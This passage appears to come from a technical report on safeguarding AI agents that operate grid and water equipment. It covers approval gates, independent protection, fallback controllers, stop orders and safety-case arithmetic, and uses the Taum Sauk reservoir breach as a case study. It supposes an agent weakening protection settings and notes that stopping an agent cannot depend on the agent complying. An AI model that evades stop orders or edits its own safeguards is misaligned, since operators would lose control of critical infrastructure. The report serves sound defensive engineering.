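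Delay can also cause harm. The 2003 cascade took about seven minutes, so a correct command that waited ten minutes for a signature would have been useless. For actions that cannot wait for a person, following CISA's advice to limit AI's active control means using conventional automation, which is reasonable where a simple relay or control loop is enough.

The disagreement is sharpest over actions that are both frequent and consequential. Planned switching is rare and can wait, so requiring approval adds little burden, while a standing permission within a tight band suits frequent small adjustments to a chlorine target. Neither arrangement suits an agent that switches breakers all day to relieve overloads. Requiring approval for each action would probably tire the approver and slow the switching, so the utility should be reluctant to grant such a scope at all until it has strong evidence that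 the other safeguards work. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows for this kind of distinction.

### How well the proposed remedies work

Approving limits in advance lets people decide when they are not in a hurry. In SPAR-H, enough extra time reduces the basic error probability from 1% to 0.1%. But a mistake in a limit affects every later command that relies on it, not just one command as a mistaken approval does, so a second engineer should check the limits. People may also put off the decision. Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved most of the excessive actions when the request came. An engineer who writes "ask the operator" for every difficult case leaves those decisions to the control room, where there is less time to think.

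Another remedy is to send only high-consequence actions to a person. A busy control room probably needs to do this, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision. In Yan's experiment the screening model sorted actions very well, referring all seven excessive ones and only three others, yet people still approved the excessive actions 46% of the time. If the screening wrongly treats an action as minor, no person reviews it. This is another reason to set the minimum level of approval by type of command and not by a score alone.

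An approval request can be much more useful if it shows the predicted effect of the action. If the request is only "Open breaker 214", the operator has to work out the effect in her head, whereas "Opening breaker 214 puts 120 MW on a line rated at 100 MW" shows her the overload. But Yan's requests were already in plain language and named the amount or recipient, so clear wording is not enough. A prediction also carries over any error in the model, such as a wrong rating. The display should therefore include the measurements behind the prediction and their age, preferably with one reading from a separate instrument.

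A second approver helps only as far as she judges independently. SPAR-H includes formulas for this, taken from an earlier method called THERP. If each person alone would miss a bad proposal with probability P, and the first has already missed it, the chance that the second misses it too is:

| Dependence between the two | Chance that the second also misses it | Both miss it, if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
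| None | P | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1% |

Two operators who sit side by side and read the same screen are probably near the bottom of the table, especially if the second can see that the first has approved. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. An engineer in another building who works from separate readings and doesn't know the first operator's answer is much closer to the top, though consulting her takes longer.

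The last remedy is to insert proposals that are known to be bad and count how many the approver catches. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends this, with the system blocking each test action before it can have any effect. It also suggests tracking how often approvers edit or reject proposals and reviewing a sample of their decisions. Airport security has long run similar tests by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage. One test a week would raise the number of bad proposals the operator sees from two a year to 54, which gives her practice and lets the utility measure how often she catches them.

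Engineers should build the tests from errors the agent has actually made, such as using a stale reading or overlooking a permit, because operators will learn to spot tests that look different from its real mistakes. They should also suspend tests during a real disturbance, when an operator might refuse an urgent command because she thinks it is a test. The block on test actions has to be reliable, because the utility would otherwise send dangerous commands to its own equipment.

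One test a week also measures an operator's miss rate only roughly. An operator who catches all 52 in a year could still have a true miss rate of up to 5.6%, at 95% confidence, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299 tests without a miss. A high miss rate shows up much sooner. If she misses five of the first 20, the utility has good reason to stop counting her approval as a strong safeguard for that kind of command, and to narrow the agent's scope until the results improve.

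## Independent protection, fallback control and stopping the agent

Gates and approvers check commands, and both will sometimes let a bad one through. Protection layers respond to the plant's condition, whatever caused it. If a power line carries too much current, its relay opens the breaker, whether the overload came from an agent's command, an operator's mistake or a tree that fell on another line.

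Independent protection can catch problems that involve no command, such as an agent that leaves a pump running while a tank fills. But it acts only when a power line is already overloaded or the tank is nearly full, and its response is crude. A relay can only disconnect the overloaded line, whereas a gate could have kept it in service by refusing the command that caused the overload.

### Relays, interlocks and safety instrumented systems

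Many relays trip after a delay that gets shorter as the current rises. A brief overload can pass without cutting off anyone's supply, but the relay stops a short circuit within a fraction of a second.

An interlock, which may be as simple as a wire or a steel bolt, prevents equipment from operating unless some condition holds. At a waterworks, a flow switch can cut the power to the dosing pump when no water is moving, because chlorine would otherwise collect in the pipe. In a substation, an interlock keeps an earthing switch from closing onto a live line. Like a gate, an interlock can block a command, but it takes the condition directly from the equipment and treats every command alike.

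A safety instrumented system protects a process with its own sensor, logic controller and valve or breaker. For example, a second chlorine analyser could close a valve on the chlorine supply at 3 milligrams per litre, even while the dosing loop is still signalling for more. If the safety system shared the dosing loop's analyser, one faulty reading could both cause an overdose and prevent the shutdown.

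### Probability of failure on demand

Protection equipment is idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the plant needs it. Engineers measure this with the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safeguard fails when it is called upon. Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year and staff test the equipment every T years. On average a fault begins halfway between two tests, so:

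PFD ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

A shutdown valve that develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and that staff test every year, has a PFD of 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or one in 200. If staff test it only every four years, the PFD rises to 0.02. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that staff repair faults at once.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems and sorts their functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). These are the bands for "low demand" functions, which the plant needs no more than once a year:

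| Level | Average PFD | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

The shutdown valve falls in the SIL 2 band with yearly tests and in the SIL 1 band with a test every four years. To claim either level, it must also meet IEC 61508's requirements for design, software and maintenance, because the failure rate λ covers only random faults and not programming mistakes. Engineers worldwide follow the standard, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), although it was not a harmonised European standard.

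An agent can make an accident more likely without changing the protection system. Suppose a plant needs its shutdown valve once in ten years, and the valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.005. The valve will then fail to stop a dangerous event about once in 2,000 years. If an agent saves money by running the plant closer to its limit, so that the plant needs the valve once a year, the valve will fail to stop a dangerous event about once in 200 years. A utility should therefore count how often its protection operates before and after it connects an agent.

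### What the standards say about AI in a safety function

Mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of technical report TR 5469. ISO and IEC published the report in 2024 as guidance, not requirements. It explains that engineers normally write a specification for a safety function and check the software against it, while a learned model gets its behaviour from data, which may omit rare but critical cases. A model that keeps learning in service also moves away from the version engineers tested.

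TR 5469 sorts AI by how close it comes to the safety function. The utility examples here are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when to trip a line |
| A2 | In the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for faults inside a relay |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool drafts relay settings |
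| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An agent changes how often protection has to operate |
| D | Outside the safety function, and too well separated to affect it | An adviser reads data exported from the plant |

An agent that operates pumps or breakers probably belongs at level C, even if it has no access to the protection system, because ISO/IEC gives a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of that level.

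The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards, but those standards apply only partly to class II and not at all to class III (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*). A large language model would presumably fall into class III.

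Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for ships that refuel with hydrogen. Their AI forecasts how a leak will spread in a closed space, so that operators can act early. They trained and tested it on leaks in an experimental channel, not on a ship. A conventional emergency shutdown operates when the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whether or not the AI is working. However, the AI and the shutdown use the same hydrogen sensors, so a failed sensor could disable both, even if their software is completely separate.

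Requirements for AI in this role are still in preparation. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 will cover both AI within safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 by the German standards body DIN. A utility would use the second arrangement with an agent. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development in October 2026. Comments on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples, had closed in April, according to ISO/IEC.

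IEC is also revising IEC 61508. Voting on the third edition of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists it as in development. An earlier draft of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, applied to class I AI, and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It left out class III, but BSI's draft of Part 3 mentioned all three classes. Until these documents are final, a utility that wants AI to decide when to trip a breaker has no settled standard to build to, whereas conventional relays have decades of standards and test records behind them.

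### The Taum Sauk reservoir

Taum Sauk, in Missouri, is a pumped-storage power station. Pumps lift water to a hilltop reservoir when electricity is cheap, and the water later runs back down through turbines. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir and its wall gave way. The details below come from the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such dams in the United States.

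The owner, AmerenUE, had two ways to stop the pumps. Pressure sensors deep in the reservoir measured the depth of the water above them, and the control system stopped the pumps when the water reached a set level. If that failed, two probes near the top of the wall were supposed to trigger an emergency stop when water touched them.

#### The false readings

The pressure sensors sat in a plastic pipe on the sloping inner face of the reservoir. Some of the pipe's fasteners failed, and it bowed sideways and lifted the sensors. A higher sensor has less water above it, so the readings fell. By the morning of the breach they were about 4 feet (1.2 metres) too low.

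AmerenUE's staff had seen warning signs. On 25 September, strong winds drove waves over the wall, and the backup probes gave no signal. Two days later the staff found that the readings were off by 0.4 feet, corrected for this in the software and took one of the three pressure sensors out of the average. In early October they found the bowed pipe and lowered the stop setting by 2 feet. The pipe moved again, so the new margin was too small. The staff planned to repair the mounting in spring 2006 and until then compared the readings with a physical gauge once a week.

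Averaging several sensors helps if one of them drifts, but it could not help here because the same pipe lifted them all. This is a common-cause failure, like the stalled alarm program that disabled both of FirstEnergy's servers in 2003.

The control system had enough data to show that something was wrong. With both pumps running, the level normally rose a foot in about 8 minutes or less, but on the night before the breach it took 20 minutes. The system recorded this but raised no alarm. Readings from another sensor, in the pipe leading down to the turbines, also diverged further from the reservoir readings on 2 and 13 December.

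#### The backup that could not work in time

The backup probes hung in a separate pipe, and both worked when investigators tested them afterwards. They had given no protection because someone had raised their settings above the lowest part of the wall, apparently to avoid false stops.

| Item | Height relative to the lowest part of the wall |
|---|---|
| The two probes in November 2004 | 30 and 24 cm below |
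| The two probes on a drawing of December 2004 | 9 and 3 cm below |
| The two probes as staff found them in September 2005 | 12 and 20 cm above |
| Highest water on 14 December 2005 (estimate) | 22 cm above |

Water was already pouring over the wall by the time it touched either probe. Two software changes also made the emergency stop less likely to operate. One required water to touch a probe for 60 seconds, so that waves would not stop the pumps. The other required both probes to be wet, where originally either one had been enough. The water covered the lower probe, but probably did not stay on the upper one for long enough, and the emergency stop never operated. FERC estimated that the lower probe acting alone, with a delay of 10 seconds, would have kept at least 9 more centimetres of water from going over the wall.

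If each probe misses one high level in 100 and the faults are independent, a system that needs only one wet probe to detect a high level misses about one in 10,000, while one that needs both misses about one in 50. But if a tenth of each probe's faults have a cause that disables both probes, such as a wrong height setting, the faults are no longer independent and the one-probe system misses about one in 1,000.

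After the breach, AmerenUE also found a misspelt variable name that had disconnected one pump from the emergency stop. The error made no difference that morning because that pump had already stopped. AmerenUE had no formal procedure for changing the PLC programs, and whoever made a change decided how much to test it. Nobody had recorded the reason for the 60-second delay.

#### The release

Water ran over the wall for about 21 minutes and washed away the rock beneath it. The breach grew to about 200 metres wide. The flow peaked within 10 minutes at about 7,700 cubic metres a second, and the reservoir was empty within 25 minutes. More than a billion gallons (nearly 4 million cubic metres) went down the mountain, according to Courthouse News. The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's home and injured his family of five, but nobody died.

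A lower dam caught most of the water without relying on sensors or software, and the river at the nearest town rose about 60 centimetres but stayed within its banks.

### Keeping the agent out of the protection settings

No AI was involved at Taum Sauk, but an agent told to reduce false stops could easily propose the same changes, since a longer delay and a requirement for two wet probes both sound reasonable. The probes fed the same PLCs that ran the pumps, so anyone who could edit the control programs could also weaken the backup.

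If an agent cannot change the protection, the utility's safety argument is much simpler. The relay will trip at its setting whatever the agent proposes, and years of tests on relays of that type count as evidence, even after the agent's model is updated. If the agent can change the setting, the utility has to show that the agent will never make a harmful change, which is nearly as hard as showing that the agent is safe without protection.

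Withholding a password is not enough to block the agent. Some relays store several groups of settings and switch between them on a remote command. Others have a test mode that disables tripping. Many safety controllers have a physical key that must be turned before anyone can load a new program, but the key is useful only if staff take it out. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia while the key was in the programming position.

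An agent can also make a relay setting wrong by changing the network around the relay. Engineers calculate relay settings for particular arrangements of the network. If an agent switches breakers and puts the network in an arrangement they never studied, a short circuit may draw less current than the relay needs to detect it. The gate therefore needs a list of the arrangements that the settings cover. An agent may still suggest a better setting, but a protection engineer should study it and load it herself.

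### Switching to a simpler controller

Protection usually disconnects equipment, so a utility would often prefer to take control away from the agent earlier and keep the plant running. The Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, does this by combining an advanced controller, a simple controller that engineers can test thoroughly, and a monitor that switches control between them. Such methods are called runtime assurance.

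At a waterworks, it would work like this:

1. The agent runs the pumps, within its scope and through its gates.
2. At fixed intervals, the monitor reads the tank level and calculates whether the simple controller could still keep it within limits if it took over at the next reading.
3. If the answer is no, or doubtful, the monitor switches control immediately.
4. The simple controller, perhaps a PLC that starts a pump at one level and stops it at another, brings the tank back to the middle of its range.
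5. A person finds out what went wrong before returning control to the agent.

A consequence check runs only when the agent makes a proposal, but the Simplex monitor runs all the time, so it also catches an agent that proposes nothing.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. For a tank that might overflow:

switching level = overflow level − fastest rise × (time between readings + time to stop the pumps) − sensor error

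Suppose the tank overflows at 5 metres and the water can rise by 2 centimetres a minute. The monitor takes a reading every minute and the pumps take 3 minutes to stop, so the water may rise for another 4 minutes after it reaches the switching level. The sensor may also be wrong by 5 centimetres. The monitor therefore has to switch at 5 − 0.02 × 4 − 0.05 = 4.87 metres. By the same reasoning, the probes at Taum Sauk should have been well below the lowest part of the wall, with extra margin for each second of delay.

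Running short of water is a harder case because the simple controller's pumps may not keep up with demand. Suppose a tank with an area of 500 square metres must stay above 2 metres. For three hours each morning the town draws 400 cubic metres an hour, but the simple controller's pumps supply only 300. The tank therefore loses 300 cubic metres, or 0.6 metres of depth. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for the tank to hold at least 2.6 metres when the morning peak begins. If the peak begins with the tank at 2.3 metres, the level is still within its limit, but the simple controller can't keep it there.

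CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to control without AI. At a waterworks, one such threshold could be ten refused proposals in an hour or a disagreement between two level sensors. The draft of TR 5469 also includes switching to a backup among its control measures. Flehmig and colleagues describe an earlier design in which a monitor informs a human supervisor, who decides whether to fall back. This is fast enough for a tank that takes hours to drain, but too slow for a power line that will overheat in minutes.

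The arrangement has weaknesses. A monitor that used the lifted sensors at Taum Sauk would have left the pumps running. The simple controller also has to be ready to take over at any moment. If it starts from the pump speeds it last used a month ago, the sudden change could send a pressure surge through the pipes, so it should follow the current speeds while the agent is in charge. A monitor that switches too readily will annoy the staff, who may then widen its limits, much as AmerenUE's staff made their probes less sensitive.

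### Why stopping is not always safe

Unlike a machine tool, which is usually safe once it stops, a power or water system has to keep supplying its customers, and its condition keeps changing after the last command. Stopping the pump that fills a tank prevents an overflow but eventually leaves the town without water. Stopping the agent that controls the pump has neither effect, because the pump stays in the state the agent left it in.

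| What the agent was doing | What happens if it simply stops | What the fallback has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a tank | The pump keeps running and the tank overflows | Stop the pump at a set level |
| Resting a pump while electricity is expensive | The tank drains | Restart the pump at a set level |
| Holding a fixed chlorine feed | The dose rises if the flow falls | Adjust the feed to the flow |
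| Discharging a battery to support the grid | The battery runs flat and the support ends suddenly | Reduce the output gradually while a generator takes over |
| Moving load between lines for maintenance | One line carries the load of two | Finish or reverse the sequence, as an operator decides |

Refusing a command can have similar effects. If a gate refuses to restart a pump because a flow reading is out of date, the tank continues to drain. For each kind of command, the utility has to decide in advance what should happen after a refusal and how long the plant can wait.

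Protection can also cause harm. The cascade in the 2003 blackout began when a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line in Ohio. The line's current was so high and its voltage so low that the relay responded as if there were a short circuit, though there was none. The power moved to other lines, and their relays began to trip as well. Each relay protects its own equipment and has no information about how much the rest of the network can carry. A utility can't rely on relays alone to protect against an agent that overloads lines, because they may save the lines and still black out the region.

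### Following a stop order

If an operator no longer trusts the agent that runs her pumps, her stop order should take effect at the broker, the component that holds the credentials for the equipment. A stop message sent to the agent would work only if the agent complied. Once she has revoked the agent's authorisations, the broker refuses every action the agent proposes.

#### Queued tasks

The agent may have proposals waiting for approval, commands scheduled for later and work handed to other programs. A stop order has to reach all of them (Water Online, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, 2026). Otherwise, an operator may switch the agent off at 3 a.m. and a pump may still start on its instructions at 5 a.m.

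Cancelling all the agent's scheduled tasks can be just as bad. Suppose the agent stops a pump at 2 a.m. and schedules it to restart at 4. The tank is at 3 metres when the pump stops and loses 0.4 metres an hour. If stopping the agent deletes the restart, the tank falls below its 2-metre minimum at 4:30. Each temporary change therefore needs a way to end without the agent, such as a timer in the PLC that restarts the pump. The operator's screen should list the cancelled tasks, starting with those that would have returned equipment to normal.

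#### Commands already sent

A stop order, like a revocation, cannot undo a command that the equipment has already carried out. The operator therefore needs a list from the broker's records of every change the agent made that is still in effect, including changes to alarm thresholds and control modes.

Only some changes should be reversed automatically. A chlorine target can safely return to a default value, but a breaker may be open to protect a crew, so only a person who has checked the permits should close it.

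#### Lost communications

A stop order may not reach a distant pumping station if the radio link has failed. An agent or its broker running at the station could then continue for hours. The safer design gives the station a short-lived permission that the control room has to keep renewing. If the permission lasts 10 minutes, the station returns to conventional control within 10 minutes of the last renewal, even if nobody can reach it.

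A short limit causes unnecessary switching where the radio often drops out for a few minutes, but a long one leaves the agent in charge for longer after a real stop. Engineers can base the limit on how long the plant can tolerate a wrong command. If the tank could overflow 40 minutes after such a command, a 10-minute limit leaves the simple controller time to act, but a one-hour limit does not. As a last resort, somebody can drive to the station and set its switch to local.

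#### Handover to the operators

After the agent stops, operators need to know the plant's state, what the fallback controls are doing and which decisions are urgent. CISA advises owners to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover AI system failures, including how to bypass or replace a failed system.

Operators can't take over the agent's work at the same pace. An agent that adjusts 30 set points every five minutes makes 8,640 changes a day, or one every 10 seconds. Conventional automation has to do most of that work, probably less efficiently, and leave operators only as many decisions as they can manage. If a utility removes the old control loops because the agent performs better, it loses that fallback.

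Operators also need regular practice to keep their manual skills, for instance one shift a month without the agent. That shift should have the usual number of staff, because a drill with three extra engineers does not show that two operators can cope at night.

Such drills can also test the stop order. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that measures such as interruptibility (how readily a system can be stopped) could serve as evidence in a functional-safety analysis. For a pumping station, the utility could record the time from the order to the agent's last effect on the equipment, any task that continued after the order, and the time until the operators had the tank levels under control. It should repeat the test with the radio link switched off, and again after each major change to the agent.

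## Building the safety case

A utility needs a safety case because its relay test records, its log of what the gate has refused and its count of the bad proposals operators have caught may not show on their own whether an agent is safe enough to start work. The safety case combines these results into an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, traces the method's first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted it.

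### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the relay on line 7 opens its breaker when the flow passes 110 MW". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as the record of a test on that relay in March. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it must include reasons to expect the relay to behave in August as it did in March, and to accept a technician's test current as a fair substitute for a real overload. Authors can easily leave the argument out, because a large collection of test records looks convincing without one.

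Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, now maintains it, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. The examples here are for an agent that adjusts generators.

| Element | Shape | Example |
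|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | "The gate refuses any command that would overload a line" |
| Strategy (how smaller claims support a larger one) | Parallelogram | "Argue over each safeguard in turn" |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | "Report of the March gate tests" |
| Context | Rounded box | "The agent may adjust three named generators" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | "Readings are less than 10 seconds old" |
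| Justification | Oval marked J | "Why the utility chose this target" |

Arrows connect each claim to whatever supports it. The arrows can't form a loop, so an author can't use the gate's reliability as evidence for the operator's reliability and also the reverse. A hollow diamond under a claim means that nobody has supported it yet.

Drawing an argument in GSN lets a critic point to a single arrow and ask why the lower box is enough to establish the upper one. SCSC warns that drawing the argument does not make it true.

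*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses three types of step in a safety case. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each safeguard. *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to a test result or document. *Substitution* replaces a claim with one that is easier to support, such as replacing "the command is safe on the real network" with "the command is safe in the gate's model". Substitution needs the most scrutiny, because sound evidence for the new claim may not support the original.

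### A worked case for one agent

Suppose a grid operator wants an agent to redispatch generation, which means changing how much individual generators produce, in order to keep power lines within their ratings. The agent may raise or lower three generators by up to 20 MW at a time, and it cannot open breakers. It makes 20,000 proposals a year, or about 55 a day. A gate checks the authorisation and the predicted effect of each proposal, an operator approves it, and relays protect the lines. The example is invented, and so is its target. The claims are:

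- G1: The agent's commands leave a line dangerously overloaded no more than once in 500 years on average.
  - G2: No path to the generators avoids the gate.
  - G3: The gate enforces the right limits.
  - G4: The operator catches unsafe proposals that the gate has passed.
  - G5: The relays work independently of the agent, the gate and the operator.
  - G6: Nobody changes the system without checking whether G2 to G5 still hold.

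G1 depends entirely on the constraints in G2 to G6, and none of these claims asserts that the agent itself is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that safety holds only under constraints, such as G1, from claims that assert safety directly.

The target also needs a justification. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects nuclear operators to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", according to its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). Under that rule, an operator that met a target of once in 500 years might still have to add a cheap safeguard that would reduce the frequency to once in 1,000 years.

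#### No path avoids the gate (G2)

The evidence would include a network diagram, the access rules on each generator's controller, and a test that tries to bypass the broker with a harmless command. A daily comparison of each generator's set-point changes with the broker's log would keep the evidence current. A change without a matching log entry means that something has bypassed the broker.

The proof by He and Yu that an agent cannot act without an authorisation could also support G2, but only if three assumptions hold: the equipment accepts changes only from the broker, the broker rejects invalid signatures, and nobody has copied the signing key. In GSN, an assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported, so the utility should enter these three as goals, each with its own evidence.

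The most serious doubt about G2 is that there may be a path nobody has listed. The company that services a turbine may have its own remote connection or install one after the test. The daily comparison would reveal an unlisted path only after something had used it.

#### The gate enforces the right limits (G3)

G3 contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that the software applies the limits engineers gave it. Rafy's tests of TwinGridShield against its own model are good evidence for this claim, as are seven small tests of individual functions, such as detecting a split network.

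The other claim is that those limits are right for the real network. Those tests don't support this claim, so the utility also needs surveys of the lines, the manufacturers' ratings, and a comparison of predicted flows with measured ones. The utility should check the ratings first, because wrong ratings weakened Rafy's gate far more than wrong demand figures did.

#### Approval works (G4)

The main evidence is the operator's record on bad proposals planted to test her, which have to resemble the ones that normally reach her. A working gate refuses the obvious overloads before she sees them, so the only unsafe proposals she sees are those it missed, and these are likely to be harder for her to catch too.

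Suppose an operator catches 90% of planted proposals that contain a wrong generator name or an old reading. She may catch almost none that depend on a wrong line rating, because her screen shows the same wrong rating that the gate used. The safety case should use her miss rate for proposals the gate wrongly passes, which the utility can measure only by planting proposals of that type.

#### Protection is independent (G5)

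Here the evidence is the relays' test records, the wiring diagrams, and proof that neither the agent nor the gate can change a relay's settings. The claim could still be false even if all of this is in order. If protection engineers took the relay settings from the same database of line ratings as the gate, one wrong entry could give the gate and the operator the wrong limit and also cause the relay to be set too high. A diagram of the connections between the devices would not show this dependence, because someone typed the shared value into each device.

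#### Changes are controlled (G6)

The utility can support G6 with a list of approved versions of the model, the gate and the relay settings, and records of who tested each change. The hardest changes to control are those that staff don't recognise as changes. A supplier may replace the model behind the agent without changing the product's name, or demand may slowly move outside the range engineers tested as a town grows.

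### Combining the safeguards

The next step is to estimate how often an unsafe proposal would get past every safeguard. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, which gives 20 unsafe proposals a year. Suppose also that the gate's miss rate is 5.63%, as Rafy measured when the model's demand figures were wrong by up to 20%, that the approver misses 10% of unsafe proposals, and that protection fails 1% of the time. Only the 5.63% comes from an experiment, which used a small test network, so these figures illustrate the method and do not predict how any real grid would behave.

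If the safeguards fail independently, the rates multiply:

20 × 0.0563 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001126 harmful events a year, or one in about 890 years

That meets the target of once in 500 years. But if the approver relies on the same faulty data as the gate, she may miss everything the gate misses. Some of those cases may also involve a fault that disables protection, such as a wrong rating in the shared database. If 10% do, the relays fail in all of that 10% and, for other reasons, in 1% of the rest, or 10.9% of cases altogether.

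| Step | All safeguards independent | Approver misses what the gate misses | Same, and 10% of these cases also disable protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals a year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pass the gate (5.63%) | 1.126 | 1.126 | 1.126 |
| Pass the approver | 0.1126 (10%) | 1.126 (100%) | 1.126 (100%) |
| Protection fails | 0.001126 (1%) | 0.01126 (1%) | 0.1227 (10.9%) |
| Average time between harmful events | 890 years | 89 years | 8 years |

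The gate's performance and the relay hardware's reliability are the same in all three columns. The result varies by a factor of more than 100 because of faults that the safeguards share.

Shared faults also change which improvements help most. A relay ten times as reliable would lengthen the 890-year interval to 8,900 years, but the 8.1-year interval in the last column to only 8.8. Taking the relay settings from a separate survey of the lines would help more. If that cut the share of cases that disable protection from 10% to 1%, the interval would rise from 8 years to 45. Giving the approver separate data, so that she again missed only 10% of what passed the gate, would raise it from 8 years to 81.

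The utility can also work backwards from its target of at most 0.002 harmful events a year. With an independent approver, 0.1126 unsafe commands a year reach the equipment, so protection may fail in at most 1.8% of those cases. Ordinary relay failures account for 1%, which leaves only about 0.8% for shared faults. The safety case has to provide evidence that shared faults stay within that limit, and testing each device separately does not provide it.

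#### What the top claim leaves out

A calculation can be correct but too narrow in scope. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses the term *defeater* for a possible reason why an argument fails. Its example is a safety case about AI and cyberattacks, and one defeater it gives is that the case considers only financial harm.

G1 has a similar gap, because an overload counts as harmful only if protection fails to stop it. A relay that works correctly still takes a line out of service, which is how the 2003 cascade began. The relays would have to respond to the agent's mistakes about once in nine years in the first column of the table, and about once a year in the other two. A utility would therefore need a second top claim that limits how often the agent may cause a line to trip, and on these numbers it might well fail to meet that limit.

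### How much testing proves

The calculation needs a miss rate for each safeguard, and a utility has to get these mostly from tests. Suppose a gate misses unsafe proposals with probability *p*. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent test proposals is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that is still plausible after a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

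The value 3 ÷ n is the upper 95% confidence bound on the miss rate. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a perfect score would have been less than 5%.

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Tests needed without a miss | Time to see that many in service, at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 years |

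A single miss increases the number of tests required. The utility would then need about 47,000 in total to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000.

#### The TwinGridShield result

Rafy's gate refused all 461 unsafe proposals in its main experiment, so the upper bound on the rate at which it accepts them is 3 ÷ 461, or 0.65%. Of the refused commands, 231 would have opened a line, 65 would have disconnected demand and 165 would have changed a generator's output. Only the last group is relevant to the redispatch agent, so the bound for that agent is 3 ÷ 165, or 1.8%.

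Even this assumes that the test proposals were representative of those the gate would receive in service, which is doubtful for several reasons. Rafy used only the most severe unsafe proposals, and a gross overload is easier to catch than one 2% over the limit. All the trials used one small network, with total demand between 82% and 108% of its normal level. Rafy also had to invent line ratings, because the standard test case has no suitable ones. Most importantly, the gate's model of the network was exact.

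The 5.63% miss rate in the calculation, which Rafy measured with wrong demand figures, is nearly nine times the 0.65% bound. The statistics were correct for the conditions of the first test but gave no protection if those conditions changed.

The gate can complete 30,000 trials in seconds, but making them representative is much harder, and running more of them would not solve that. A utility could start from a full year of recorded network states and use proposals from the actual agent, including many close to the limits. It should score those proposals with a separate, more detailed model that uses ratings engineers have checked in the field.

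#### The limits Littlewood and Strigini found

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far testing can go for the most critical software. Civil aircraft, for example, had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Suppose a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, its failure rate is constant, and nobody had any prior knowledge of that rate. Then:

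chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After one year without a failure, a system has a 1 in 2 chance of running another year without one, and a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of running another ten. To have even odds of running another billion hours without a failure, it would first have to run a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found that the good reasons an engineer may have to expect better than this, such as a simple design or a long record with similar products, add less confidence than people hope. If a development method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). A supplier whose first eight agents all succeeded could therefore justify 90% confidence in the ninth, and only if it were really similar to the others.

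Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units between the 40th failure and the 130th, less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Early tests had found the faults that appeared often, so the remaining, rarer faults took longer to find, and fixing each one improved reliability less.

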